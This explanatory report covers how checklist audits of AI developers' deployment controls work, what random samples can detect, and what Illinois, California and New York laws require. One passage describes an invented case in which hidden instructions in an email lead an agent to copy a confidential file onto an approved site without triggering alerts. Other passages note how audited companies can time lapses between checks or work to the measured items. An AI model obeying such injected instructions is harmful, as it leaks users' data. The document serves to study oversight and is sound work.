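# Checklist audits of AI developers' deployment controls: what they detect and what they miss

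## Deployment controls and the three kinds of audit

Deployment controls are the safeguards an AI developer places between a model and the people and systems it can affect. Each one limits what the model can do, who can use it, or how long a failure lasts. Examples include a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent and a procedure for withdrawing a faulty model from service. The term also covers safeguards on models that a company uses only in-house, since staff can misuse an unreleased model.

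Most people who depend on these safeguards cannot see them. By May 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, documents that set out how they intend to keep the risks of their most capable models acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders, and often a company's own directors, have little way of knowing whether the company follows its framework.

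*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims against evidence. Inspectors in many industries use a checklist of fixed questions, each with a criterion for passing and a note of what evidence counts. A checklist makes results comparable between companies and lets an inspector finish within a time-limited visit. Brundage and colleagues warn, however, that rigid standards can decay into box-ticking that misses the real risks, and that standards bodies take years to revise their rules while AI capabilities change within months.

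### The controls and the records they leave

An auditor cannot watch a control at work in past months, so most of the evidence is whatever record the control left behind.

The release gate is the decision point before a model reaches users or staff. Named people compare test results with limits the company has set, then approve, delay or refuse the release. This process produces test reports, sign-offs and committee minutes. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest checking such records for a documented case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision, and for any release that went ahead despite a recorded and unresolved safety concern. A gate that has never held back a release may still be sound, but the auditor has little evidence that it can block one.

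Input filters screen a request before it reaches the model, and output filters screen the answer before it reaches the user. Many are classifiers, smaller models trained to distinguish permitted text from forbidden text. An auditor can examine the filters' configuration files, logs of blocked requests, and the results of tests in which people tried to get past them. Identity checks and access tiers determine which version each user gets. An anonymous user may get the standard product, while a vetted security firm gets one with fewer restrictions. For these controls, the auditor looks for the verification files, the list of accounts in each tier, and the approvals for any exceptions.

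Usage monitoring detects patterns across many requests that a filter judging one request at a time would miss, such as a single person spreading an attack over several accounts. Its records consist of alerts and notes on what a reviewer did about each. Account suspension cuts off a user after the company finds abuse, and the case file should record the grounds, the date and any later reinstatement.

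Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, also need network and tool permissions that restrict the sites, files and commands they can reach. The permission settings and connection logs serve as records of this control. Incident reporting notifies the people who must act on a failure, inside the company and sometimes outside it, and produces time-stamped reports with an analysis of the cause. Rollback returns the service to an earlier model or earlier settings. The deployment history records each rollback, but a company that has never needed one may have only the results of drills.

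Some of these records do not last. Gomez and colleagues give an invented but plausible audit finding in which a company's incident logs recorded too little of each flagged conversation, and the company deleted key material under its ordinary data-retention rule before anyone had investigated. An auditor who arrived six months later could not tell whether the company had handled an incident well. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, such as 90 days.

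### How an inspection runs

The auditor and the company first agree on the declared scope, meaning the systems, sites and records to examine. This step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the audit will miss any fault outside the scope, however careful the later work is. Brundage and colleagues note that a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. They want auditors to be free to widen the inquiry as evidence comes in, and to report what they left out and why, including any refusal of access.

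Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to make a safety framework checkable. The first is to work from the framework's own wording. The second, the checklist method, is to translate the framework into a list of controls and check whether the company has implemented each one. The third is to translate it into processes and judge whether each has reached a target level of maturity.

The auditors then request documents. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and published policies, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and system documentation, shows how it means to carry out those intentions. Operational evidence comes from staff interviews and outside inquiries, and technical evidence comes from monitoring systems and code. The kinds are listed roughly from least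 to most sensitive, so a company's security team will most strongly resist sharing the technical evidence, which is often the best proof of what happened.

Interviews let the auditor compare what staff do with what the procedures prescribe. Homewood and colleagues cite research reporting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management, but also list self-censorship among the obstacles.

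The auditor then checks a sample, since nobody can read every log. An auditor might select 40 suspended accounts out of several thousand and trace each from the first alert to the final decision. It matters who selects the accounts, because a company that does so itself will probably pick cases it handled well.

When the evidence does not satisfy a checklist item, the auditor records a finding, usually graded by severity, with a recommendation, a responsible person and a due date. The company can correct factual errors in the report before it becomes final. It then carries out the corrective action, and the auditor closes the finding only after seeing evidence that the correction is in place.

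The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the plants of food, drug and medical device makers in a similar way. According to FDA's *Inspections to Protect the Food Supply*, investigators show their credentials, issue a notice of inspection and interview the management, asking among other things what it has done about any earlier problems of concern to public health. They walk through the plant, typically from incoming ingredients to outgoing product, and usually ask for more records afterward. At the end they hand over a written list of significant observations, known as Form 483 in food and drug plants, and request a written response within 15 working days. The agency makes its ruling only after reviewing the full report, according to Michael Rogers, writing as its associate commissioner for regulatory affairs (*Inspections Yield Valuable Results, Regardless of Classification*).

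FDA investigators base their second request for records partly on what they have just seen on the factory floor. An audit done from a folder of documents has no obvious counterpart to this step. To choose records the same way, an AI auditor would need something like supervised, read-only access to the live system.

### Routine, follow-up and complaint audits

A routine audit is a scheduled or randomly timed inspection that needs no suspicion of a fault. The FDA calls this surveillance. US law requires the agency to inspect high-risk domestic food facilities at least once every three years, other domestic food facilities at least once every five, and makers of infant formula annually. For drugs already on the market, the agency ranks plants each year with a risk model, and selection does not in itself signal a quality problem, according to the FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance*.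 In more than 90% of its inspections, the agency found acceptable compliance with drug-manufacturing rules. Because an inspection is, as Rogers puts it, "a snapshot in time", that finding is reassuring only about the state of the plants when investigators visited.

Audit findings go out of date quickly in AI. Gomez and colleagues report that internal auditors across industries typically review high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models have come out roughly every 110 days, so about three new models could appear between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues would therefore vary the timing by what is being inspected: annual or semi-annual reviews for release gates and incident response, a review prompted by each major release, and automated monitoring for settings that can change on any day. An audit prompted by a release still counts as routine, because nobody suspects a fault. The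 FDA's application-based inspections are similar. They check the manufacturer before a new product goes on sale, and FDA investigators carry them out for about a fifth of the application reviews the agency conducts.

A follow-up audit checks whether the company has corrected earlier findings. After a drug inspection, the FDA puts the plant in one of three classes: no action indicated, voluntary action indicated, or official action indicated. The last class can hold up the plant's pending drug applications, and the FDA will generally change it only after its investigators have verified the corrections on site. Because a follow-up focuses on earlier findings, it can miss new problems. An inspector sent back to confirm that a company has repaired its incident logs may do that well but never look at agent permissions loosened since the first audit. For developers that have had a serious incident,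 Gomez and colleagues suggest semi-annual or quarterly audits for a time, to confirm that the repair still works after further changes to the model.

A complaint audit begins with a report from a user, an employee, a competitor or an outside group. Regulators also call it a for-cause inspection, though the FDA's version can also begin after a product recall or an outbreak of foodborne illness. The FDA does not always separate for-cause inspections from follow-ups in the same way. Its food programme treats a for-cause inspection as a kind of compliance follow-up, while its general list of inspection types puts some checks on earlier corrections under "for-cause". The two are worth separating for AI developers because auditors may learn something new from a complaint, whereas a follow-up starts from what they already know.

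A complaint gives the inspector a date, an account or a described behaviour to pursue, so it can lead to faults that no item on the routine form covers. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance, which suits the investigation of complaints. But someone has to notice the fault and be willing to report it. A person who wanted forbidden instructions and got them because a filter failed has no reason to complain. Employees may be the only people able to report such a failure, and Brundage and colleagues want protected whistleblowing channels, and even bounties, at the highest levels of assurance.

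Each kind of audit produces information that the others can use. A complaint audit that confirms a fault produces findings for a follow-up audit to check, and it may show that the routine form needs a new question. Inspectors can judge a complaint against the history from routine audits, and that history also affects which sites are inspected next. The FDA, for example, may use a plant's compliance record when it picks sites for targeted inspections. If complaints about a developer never reach the people who write its checklist, the same fault can pass the routine audit year after year.

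### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors judge a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. The first is whether the control would do its job if it worked as described. The second is whether it worked as described over a stated period.

Suppose a developer's written policy is that a filter screens every answer for help with cyberattacks. To assess the design, an auditor reads the specification, checks the blocking threshold, reviews how the filter held up against testers' attacks, and finds no problems. But in March, the sales team had the filter switched off for four large customers who found that it slowed their service, and nobody amended the policy. A document review will miss this change, and so will a test of the public product, because ordinary accounts still have the filter. The auditor will find it only by pulling the live settings for every customer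 on several dates, or by sampling requests from each customer's traffic and checking that the filter returned a verdict on each one.

The example is invented but realistic. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers may give certain customers systems with fewer guardrails, which limits what anyone can learn by testing public products. Such an exemption may be legitimate. If the right people approved and recorded it, the auditor would find that the policy is out of date. Otherwise, the control failed for those four customers from March onwards. The stated period also matters, because an auditor who confirmed in February that the filter was on for everybody would have been right.

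Conversely, a control can operate as written but be poorly designed. For example, a filter can run on every account at all hours and still miss most harmful requests in a language its builders never tested.

Evidence of how controls are designed is easier to get and less sensitive, which tempts auditors and developers to stop there. Gomez and colleagues insist that without interviews, incident records and similar operational material, an audit can assess only the design. They cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies on paper but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers exploited them in the company's 2017 data breach.

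A company could also pass on both counts for every control and still have a set of controls that is too weak for the danger. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework, as the company implements it, is enough to contain the risk. Checklists are much better suited to compliance reviews.

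### Who does the inspecting

Internal auditors work for the developer but report to its board rather than to the teams whose work they check. They have the most access, over the longest time, and sensitive material can stay inside the company. A company can also combine in-house and outsourced auditors. Gomez and colleagues describe how the British bank Monzo went from a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024. Outside readers, though, may see the work as a company assessing itself, and Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit not independent enough to give credible assurance by itself.

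Hired outside auditors may be accounting firms, law firms, security firms or specialists in testing AI models. They are more independent, but the developer pays them and the contract determines what they may see. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but concede that an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year may still be inclined to report favourably.

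Government inspectors get their authority from law. The FDA can withhold approvals, and if a company still fails to correct violations, the Department of Justice can ask a federal court, on the agency's behalf, for an injunction or a seizure of the drugs. A hired auditor whom a company refuses can do little more than record the refusal or resign. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), an early proposal for auditing AI developers, included a mixed form, an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions. An AI developer's legal duties where it operates determine which of these inspectors it must admit.

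### Auditing controls and testing capabilities

An audit of controls checks whether the developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release, whether the results went to the people who decide on release, and whether the filters they then required were switched on. In the capability test itself, specialists try to draw out a dangerous skill, for instance by having the model try to break into a practice network, and report how far it got. Much of the outside scrutiny of AI developers has been capability testing. Gomez and colleagues, writing in December 2025, found little evidence that outside scrutiny extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with safety frameworks.

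Neither exercise can replace the other. An auditor may establish that monitoring catches attempts to break the model's restrictions without learning how often such attempts succeed or how much harm a successful one could do. A capability test does not show whether a thief could copy the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and run it without safeguards.

The two overlap when an auditor reviews a test without repeating it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the research organisation METR reviewed the company's method for testing whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerously capable. METR worked from documentation, without access to the weights, and made recommendations. Such a review can show that a test was well designed, but it cannot independently confirm the score.

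In red teaming, testers take on an attacker's mindset and look for flaws in the model or the controls around it. Unlike checklist auditors, they are free to try things nobody has written down. Brundage and colleagues, who otherwise favour standard audit procedures, regard this loosely structured search as essential for finding new kinds of failure.

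## A worked checklist and the arithmetic of what it can find

Northmere, an invented developer, sells the public a chat assistant and sells businesses an agent that handles email, files and web forms. An inspector has two weeks to audit it using a ten-item checklist.

Published checklists supply much of the material for such a form. Galdon Clavell wrote *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023) for a pool of experts run by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, but the views in it are her own. It focuses on bias and personal data but includes yes/no questions on version control, log files, human intervention and records of earlier abnormal behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) for companies that build applications on AI models. These guidelines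 are closer to what Northmere needs and cover release testing, filters, agent boundaries, monitoring, incidents and rollback.

The numerical limits and the items on access tiers and suspension in the form below are illustrative. A critical failure is one that could let serious harm happen before anyone could step in, so Northmere must correct it at once or withdraw the feature. Northmere has 30 days to correct a major failure and until the next audit to correct a minor one.

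| Control | Question | Pass criterion | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release gate | Did the required tests and approvals come before each release in the past 12 months? | Yes for every release, including changes to filters | Deployment log, test reports, dated sign-offs | Critical |
| 2. Filter coverage | Did the filters run on every customer's traffic? | Settings match the approved ones on 12 random dates, apart from exceptions with written approval | Settings history; requests from each business customer, with the filter's verdicts | Critical |
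| 3. Filter strength | Do the filters stop known attacks? | They block at least 95% of the inspector's test requests in each of ten languages | Test on the live product | Major |
| 4. Access tiers | Did users pass an identity check before they got the less restricted version? | Yes for all 60 randomly drawn accounts | Verification files, dates of access | Major |
| 5. Usage monitoring | How long did staff take to review alerts? | Under 24 hours, with a recorded decision, for all 60 randomly drawn high-priority alerts | Alert log, reviewers' notes | Major |
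| 6. Monitoring outages | Does anyone find out when monitoring stops? | The engineer on call gets a warning within 15 minutes of a test interruption | Supervised test, outage records | Critical |
| 7. Account suspension | Did staff cut off users after confirming abuse? | Within one day, linked accounts included, in all 40 randomly drawn cases | Case files, later login records | Major |
| 8. Agent permissions | Can the agent reach only approved tools, sites and files? | All 20 attempts to reach forbidden targets fail and raise an alert | Supervised test, connection logs | Critical |
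| 9. Incident response | Did staff report each incident on time and check that the correction worked? | Yes for every incident in the past 12 months | Incident records, correction tickets | Major |
| 10. Rollback | Can engineers restore an earlier version quickly? | A drill in the past six months restored the model and its filter settings within an hour | Drill records, deployment history | Major; minor if the drill is only overdue |

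Some items need no sample. Northmere might make 20 releases and have a dozen incidents in a year, and an inspector can read the file on each. There are far more alerts and accounts, so items 4, 5 and 7 rely on a random sample.

### Turning a weak item into a strong one

Item 5 could have been "Is there a monitoring policy?" Northmere would then pass by handing over a document that nobody follows.

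It is easy to find published questions that are almost as loose. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of published checklists, reproduces the 86 cards of PLOT4ai, a project that helps developers think through the threats to an AI system. On one card, the team considers whether it has enough dedicated resources to monitor the algorithm, and on another, whether it needs to red-team the system. These questions suit a design meeting, but an inspector could hardly fail a company on the word "enough".

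The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines contain both weak and strong items. For the logging policy, auditors mostly check whether the document names an accountable official, gets a yearly review and has reached the right staff. For log monitoring, they inspect evidence that staff reviewed anomalies and acted on them in time. This is a much stronger check, but auditors judge timeliness against the company's own process, so a company that allows itself 30 days to review an alert will pass if it takes 30 days. For incident metrics, auditors verify that the company collects figures such as the mean time to respond, but the guidelines set no maximum response time.

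A mean can also hide a single very late review. If staff reviewed 59 alerts within an hour each and the sixtieth after 30 days, the mean would be about 13 hours, well within a 24-hour limit. The strong version of item 5 therefore reads, "For 60 randomly drawn alerts, show the time to review," and the inspector looks at each of the 60 review times.

Several details need to be settled before the item is usable. The inspector, not Northmere, should draw the sample, and should draw it from the whole year. The clock should start when the system raises the alert, because starting it when the alert is assigned would leave out any time spent in a queue. A missing record should count as a failure unless other evidence makes up for it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, has a similar rule. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, requires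 an auditor who cannot examine a selected item to consider why, including what the missing item implies about the integrity of management or staff.

The list of alerts may be incomplete. The PCAOB notes that an auditor who samples recorded items cannot discover items that the company never recorded. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor starts from shipping documents, where the missing sales would have left a trace. An inspector who samples alerts at Northmere can find that staff reviewed them late, but not that the system failed to raise one. To find missed alerts, the inspector has to start from the raw requests, or send test requests that should trigger an alert and check whether they appear in the list. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends both kinds of check in places. Its auditors compare inventories of AI tools with product documentation and architecture diagrams, and they run controlled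 tests in several languages to see whether monitoring detects a simulated problem.

### What 60 records can show

Let *p* be the share of records that are faulty and *n* the number the inspector draws. One random record is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of drawing at least one faulty record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The formula assumes that the sample is random and much smaller than the list, and that the inspector recognises every fault they see.

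| Share of records at fault | Chance of finding one in 60 | In 300 | In 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 26% | 95% |

A sample of 60 is thus likely to expose a control that hardly works but can easily miss rare failures. Suppose Northmere's systems raise 100,000 high-priority alerts a year and staff review 0.1% of them, or 100, after the deadline. An inspector who draws 60 alerts has a 94% chance of finding no late reviews.

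Detection also depends on how reliably the inspector recognises a faulty record. If 1% of records are faulty, an inspector who checks 60 and recognises every fault has a 45% chance of finding at least one. If the inspector recognises a faulty record only 70% of the time, the chance falls to 34%.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all 60 alerts are fine is (1 − *p*)^60, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 4.9%. At any higher rate, a sample of 60 would be clean less than one time in 20. An inspector who finds no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4.9%, which is a much weaker claim than that the control works. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean records.

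The FDA's *Sampling Plans* gives US inspectors of medical device makers a table for this. At 95% confidence, no failures in 35 records support an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate, and no failures in 72 support a limit of 5%. With one failure, the 5% limit takes 115 records. For a life-supporting device, the inspector may choose the 99% table, where the 5% limit takes 107 clean records. The figures are slightly stricter than the formula above, which requires only 59 clean records for the 5% limit at 95% confidence. They fit a two-sided confidence interval, which puts half of the permitted error at each end. On that basis, 60 clean records would give an upper limit of 6.0%. The FDA also warns its inspectors that a plan allowing one or two failures is only for gauging how common a problem is, and that no violation is acceptable.

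The limit should be lower when a failure would do more harm. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who wants high assurance from the sample alone might tolerate a deviation rate of 5% or less, and one who also has other tests to rely on might accept 10% or more. These rates are reasonable partly because a breach of procedure in bookkeeping often does no damage. A payment without a recorded approval, for example, may still be a proper payment. Most late alerts at an AI developer will also be harmless false alarms. But if one alert in 10,000 concerns someone making real progress toward a weapon, a 5% limit provides little reassurance, and no random sample of practical size is likely to include that alert.

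The inspector can do better by grouping the requests by customer before sampling them. In the earlier example, a sales team had a filter switched off for four large customers. If those four account for 0.5% of all requests, a random sample of 60 has a 26% chance of including at least one of theirs. An inspector who instead draws a few requests from every business customer, as in item 2, is almost certain to find the gap.

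### Lapses that come and go

Some controls fail completely for a while and then recover. Suppose an engineer turns off Northmere's output filter while fixing another problem, and nobody turns it back on for 14 days. An inspector who checks the settings on one random day of the year has a 14/365 chance, or 3.8%, of seeing the lapse. Checking records of the settings on 12 different random days raises the chance to 38%.

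Twelve dates spaced evenly through the year, with a random starting point, do a little better, at 46%, because no two fall close together. But a company that knows the pattern can schedule its risky changes between checks. Checks no more than 14 days apart would catch every 14-day lapse. An inspector would also catch every such lapse by reading a complete change history that nobody can alter.

Random requests from the whole year are another good source. If traffic is steady, 14 days hold 3.8% of the year's requests, so 60 random requests have about a 90% chance of including at least one from the lapse. This works only if the log kept requests that went through without a filter verdict. If the filter software also writes the log, the 14 days may be missing from it.

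These figures assume that the timing of the lapse is unrelated to the timing of the inspection. An announced visit breaks this assumption. Staff who know an inspector will read the settings on Tuesday can restore them on Monday, and the one-day check then finds nothing, however long the lapse lasted.

### The odds that a complaint exposes a fault

A complaint audit, by contrast, finds a fault only if four steps succeed: someone notices the event, that person reports it, the company or regulator takes up the report, and the inspector confirms the fault.

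The probabilities in this example are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Suppose someone notices an event with probability 0.3 and, having noticed it, reports it with probability 0.2. The report is taken up with probability 0.5 and, if taken up, confirmed with probability 0.7. A single event then leads to a confirmed finding with probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.021, or 2.1%. If the same fault causes 50 independent events, the probability that at least one leads to a confirmed finding is 1 − 0.979^50, or about 65%.

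Complaints are therefore a fair way to find frequent faults that annoy people, but a poor way to find rare ones. They work even less well when a filter lets through forbidden instructions and the only people who notice are the users who wanted them. If the chance of a report falls from 0.2 to 0.002, 50 events produce a finding only 1% of the time.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that events are independent. Fifty events with a common cause tend to be equally visible or equally invisible. Suppose that users never notice half of all faults, and notice events from the other half with probability 0.6. The average probability is still 0.3, but the chance of a finding after 50 events drops from 65% to 44%, and it could never exceed 50%, however many events occurred. Responses to complaints aren't independent either. Once a clerk has dismissed one complaint as a misunderstanding,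 the next 20 may get the same reply, or 20 similar letters in a week may persuade somebody to look. Replacing these guesses would require counts from real complaint systems.

### Five reasons a fault stays unseen

A routine audit finds a fault only if five conditions hold, each of which can fail by itself: an item on the form covers the fault, the inspector's sample includes it, the records reflect what happened, the affected system is within the declared scope, and the fault is visible in a single control.

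The checklist may have no item that covers a fault. Suppose Northmere adds a voice mode two months after the inspectorate finalizes the form, and its filters work only on text. All ten items still pass, because they were written for typed conversations. Galdon Clavell concedes that even the most thorough method can miss things, such as variables whose effect appears only once a system is in real use.

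The sample, or the period the audit covers, may not contain the fault. The formulas describe this case, and it is the only one of the five that auditors can fix by examining more records. The PCAOB separates sampling risk, the chance that a sample differs from the whole, from nonsampling risk, which remains even when an auditor examines every item. It says good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible (its paragraph on the subject changes in December 2026). That may be a fair expectation in bookkeeping, where auditors have long experience of how accounts go wrong. It is hard to justify for AI agents, because nobody yet has a full list of the ways they fail.

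The records may make a control look as if it works when it does not. An analyst with 400 alerts to clear in a morning can open each one and mark it "no action" with little thought. Every record then shows a prompt review and a decision, so item 5 passes. To catch this, the inspector must read some of the conversations behind the alerts and judge whether the decisions were right. For high-risk systems, Galdon Clavell also recommends what she calls an adversarial audit, in which the auditor collects evidence from outside the company, for instance by interviewing users or creating fake profiles, to verify that the company's information was complete and accurate.

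A fault can also lie outside the declared scope. Northmere and the inspector agreed to examine the two products on sale, but Northmere's engineers use an unreleased agent in-house with far wider permissions. A perfect score on item 8 does not cover that agent.

Finally, several controls can each pass and still produce a fault together. Northmere's agent has permission to read a customer's email and to fill in forms on approved websites, and both permissions are sensible. An attacker sends the customer an email with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, copying a confidential file into a form on an approved site where the attacker can read it. The agent never tries to reach a forbidden target, so item 8 passes and nothing raises an alert.

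Small failure rates also add up across steps. Suppose that stopping an abusive user takes four steps: the system logs the request, it raises an alert, a reviewer reads the alert in time, and staff suspend the account. If each step works 95% of the time, independently, each could pass a test that tolerates 5% failures. But all four work together only 81% of the time, so nearly one abusive user in five is not stopped. For financial controls, the PCAOB treats controls that are effective only in combination as a single procedure and counts a failure in any of them as a failure of the whole. Northmere's inspector could do the same by following 60 abusive requests from the first message to the suspension, instead of sampling alerts and suspensions separately.

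### Working to the measured items

The five reasons would apply even if Northmere had never seen the form. In practice, Northmere will have seen the form, and after a year or two it will affect how the company directs its effort.

The economic argument comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They consider a principal, such as an employer, who wants an agent, such as an employee, to do several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills because the tests do not measure those. In a footnote, they mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her class the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

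In a version with two tasks, the agent spends *t*₁ hours on the measured task and *t*₂ on the unmeasured one, at a personal cost *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) that depends only on the total. The measured task pays α per hour and the other pays nothing. Moving an hour from the second task to the first leaves the cost unchanged and earns α more, so the agent keeps moving hours until *t*₂ is zero. A higher α makes the agent work more, but only on the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured task should be, and that a fixed wage with no reward for performance can be the best contract.

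Suppose Northmere's business customers require a clean audit. Managers will watch the 24-hour limit on alerts, because missing it would cost them sales. They can meet it by hiring reviewers, which is the intended response. They can also meet it by raising the threshold so that fewer messages trigger an alert, or by moving people from the search for new kinds of abuse to the review queue. None of these requires dishonesty, and all three improve the audit results, but the last two may make the product less safe.

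The model leaves out a good deal, including Northmere's other reasons to care about unmeasured safety work, such as the risk of lawsuits, its reputation and its staff's convictions. Because of these, the effort will not fall to zero. The argument predicts the direction of the drift but not its size.

As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs so that one worker has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the rest. At Northmere, the people who search for unknown failures would have their own budget and not be judged on the audit. An inspectorate could also keep a few items secret, or change them each year, though this would make results somewhat harder to compare between years.

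### The case for standard forms

A standard form can miss faults in many ways, but there are still good reasons to use one, some stronger than others.

One is comparability. Galdon Clavell notes that audits help buyers compare systems and vendors, which they could not do if every auditor chose different questions. But two developers can get the same mark with very different failure rates. A developer that misses the deadline on 0.1% of alerts will show 60 clean records 94% of the time, and one that misses it 30 times as often, on 3% of alerts, will still do so 16% of the time. The two companies must also define a high-priority alert the same way. A cautious developer whose filters flag more messages gives its reviewers more to do, and could score worse than a lax one. A form that requires the failure count, the sample size and the rule for raising alerts would let readers allow for some of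 these differences.

Fairness is a stronger argument for checklists. When the questions are fixed and the criteria published, a company knows in advance what the inspector will require and can appeal if the inspector departs from them. Inspectors also have less room to be lenient with a company they like or to invent faults in one they dislike. Whether they apply a checklist evenly in practice is an empirical question. But a company that knows the criteria in advance can also concentrate its effort on what they cover.

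Forms also take little time and money to use. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems* (1999) introduced a common inspection method for device makers and presented it as efficient and comprehensive. The PCAOB lets auditors accept some uncertainty from sampling when checking everything would take too much time and money relative to the harm from a wrong conclusion. Otherwise, they must examine all the data. Part of that trade-off has changed for an AI developer because alert logs are digital, and a short program can compute the time to review for all 100,000 alerts about as easily as for 60. The inspector could then keep the sample for questions that need judgment, such as whether the reviewer made the right decision. The 5.8% limit in the table applies to reading by hand, and there is little reason to accept it for a question about timestamps.

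The best argument for a form is that it sets a minimum an inspector can enforce. An inspector who reports that 11 of 60 alerts waited more than 24 hours is less likely to face a long dispute than one who reports that monitoring is inadequate. If a control fails on a tenth of its records, a sample of 60 will include at least one failure 99.8% of the time, and a filter that was never installed will fail item 2 on the first request the inspector opens. Ten items and a modest sample are therefore enough for a regulator to catch developers that have written policies and done little else. But a developer that has done the work will usually pass the same form with its remaining faults in place if those faults are rare or lie between its controls.

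## What laws and agreements ask auditors to check

An inspector needs the right to see Northmere's records before using the ten-item form there. Laws and agreements can provide that right, and their wording determines what the inspector checks the records against. Of the laws passed by December 2026, only Illinois's requires developers of the most capable AI models to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, EU law lets a regulator investigate, and an accord signed at the White House depends on the companies' promises.

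### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, requires large frontier developers to arrange audits. These companies train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the act does not specify which standards suit a content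 filter or an agent's permissions.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires the company to publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of in-house use. Northmere's inspector missed an unreleased agent because it was outside the declared scope. An Illinois auditor would have better grounds to ask about such an agent. But the framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so most controls against ordinary fraud or harassment would fall outside the audit.

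The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. The act does not make clear whether "materials" includes live settings and raw traffic. An auditor would need these to discover, for example, that the sales team had switched off a filter for a few customers.

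In the report, the auditor states whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses the internal controls in detail and describes the method. The act does not set a minimum sample, a period that the evidence must cover or an assurance level (a stated degree of confidence in the conclusion). Two auditors could therefore both report substantial compliance even if one read a folder of policies and the other tested every customer's filter. A careful reader could tell the difference from the description of the method, unless the company has redacted it.

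Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and anything that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The officials who decide on enforcement may therefore see no more than the public does.

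Only the attorney general can sue under the act. A company that skips the audit or doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. An unfavourable report carries no penalty by itself, and the act sets no deadline for correcting the problems an auditor finds.

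### California and New York: disclosure, and rules for auditors

California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. It requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report specified critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. DLA Piper finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except for the Illinois audits.

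California and New York require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks. Unlike Illinois, neither state requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed for an audit requirement, but neither final law included one. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

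Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026, which regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the rules. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register under AB 1405. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must report the audit's limits, the corrective measures for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

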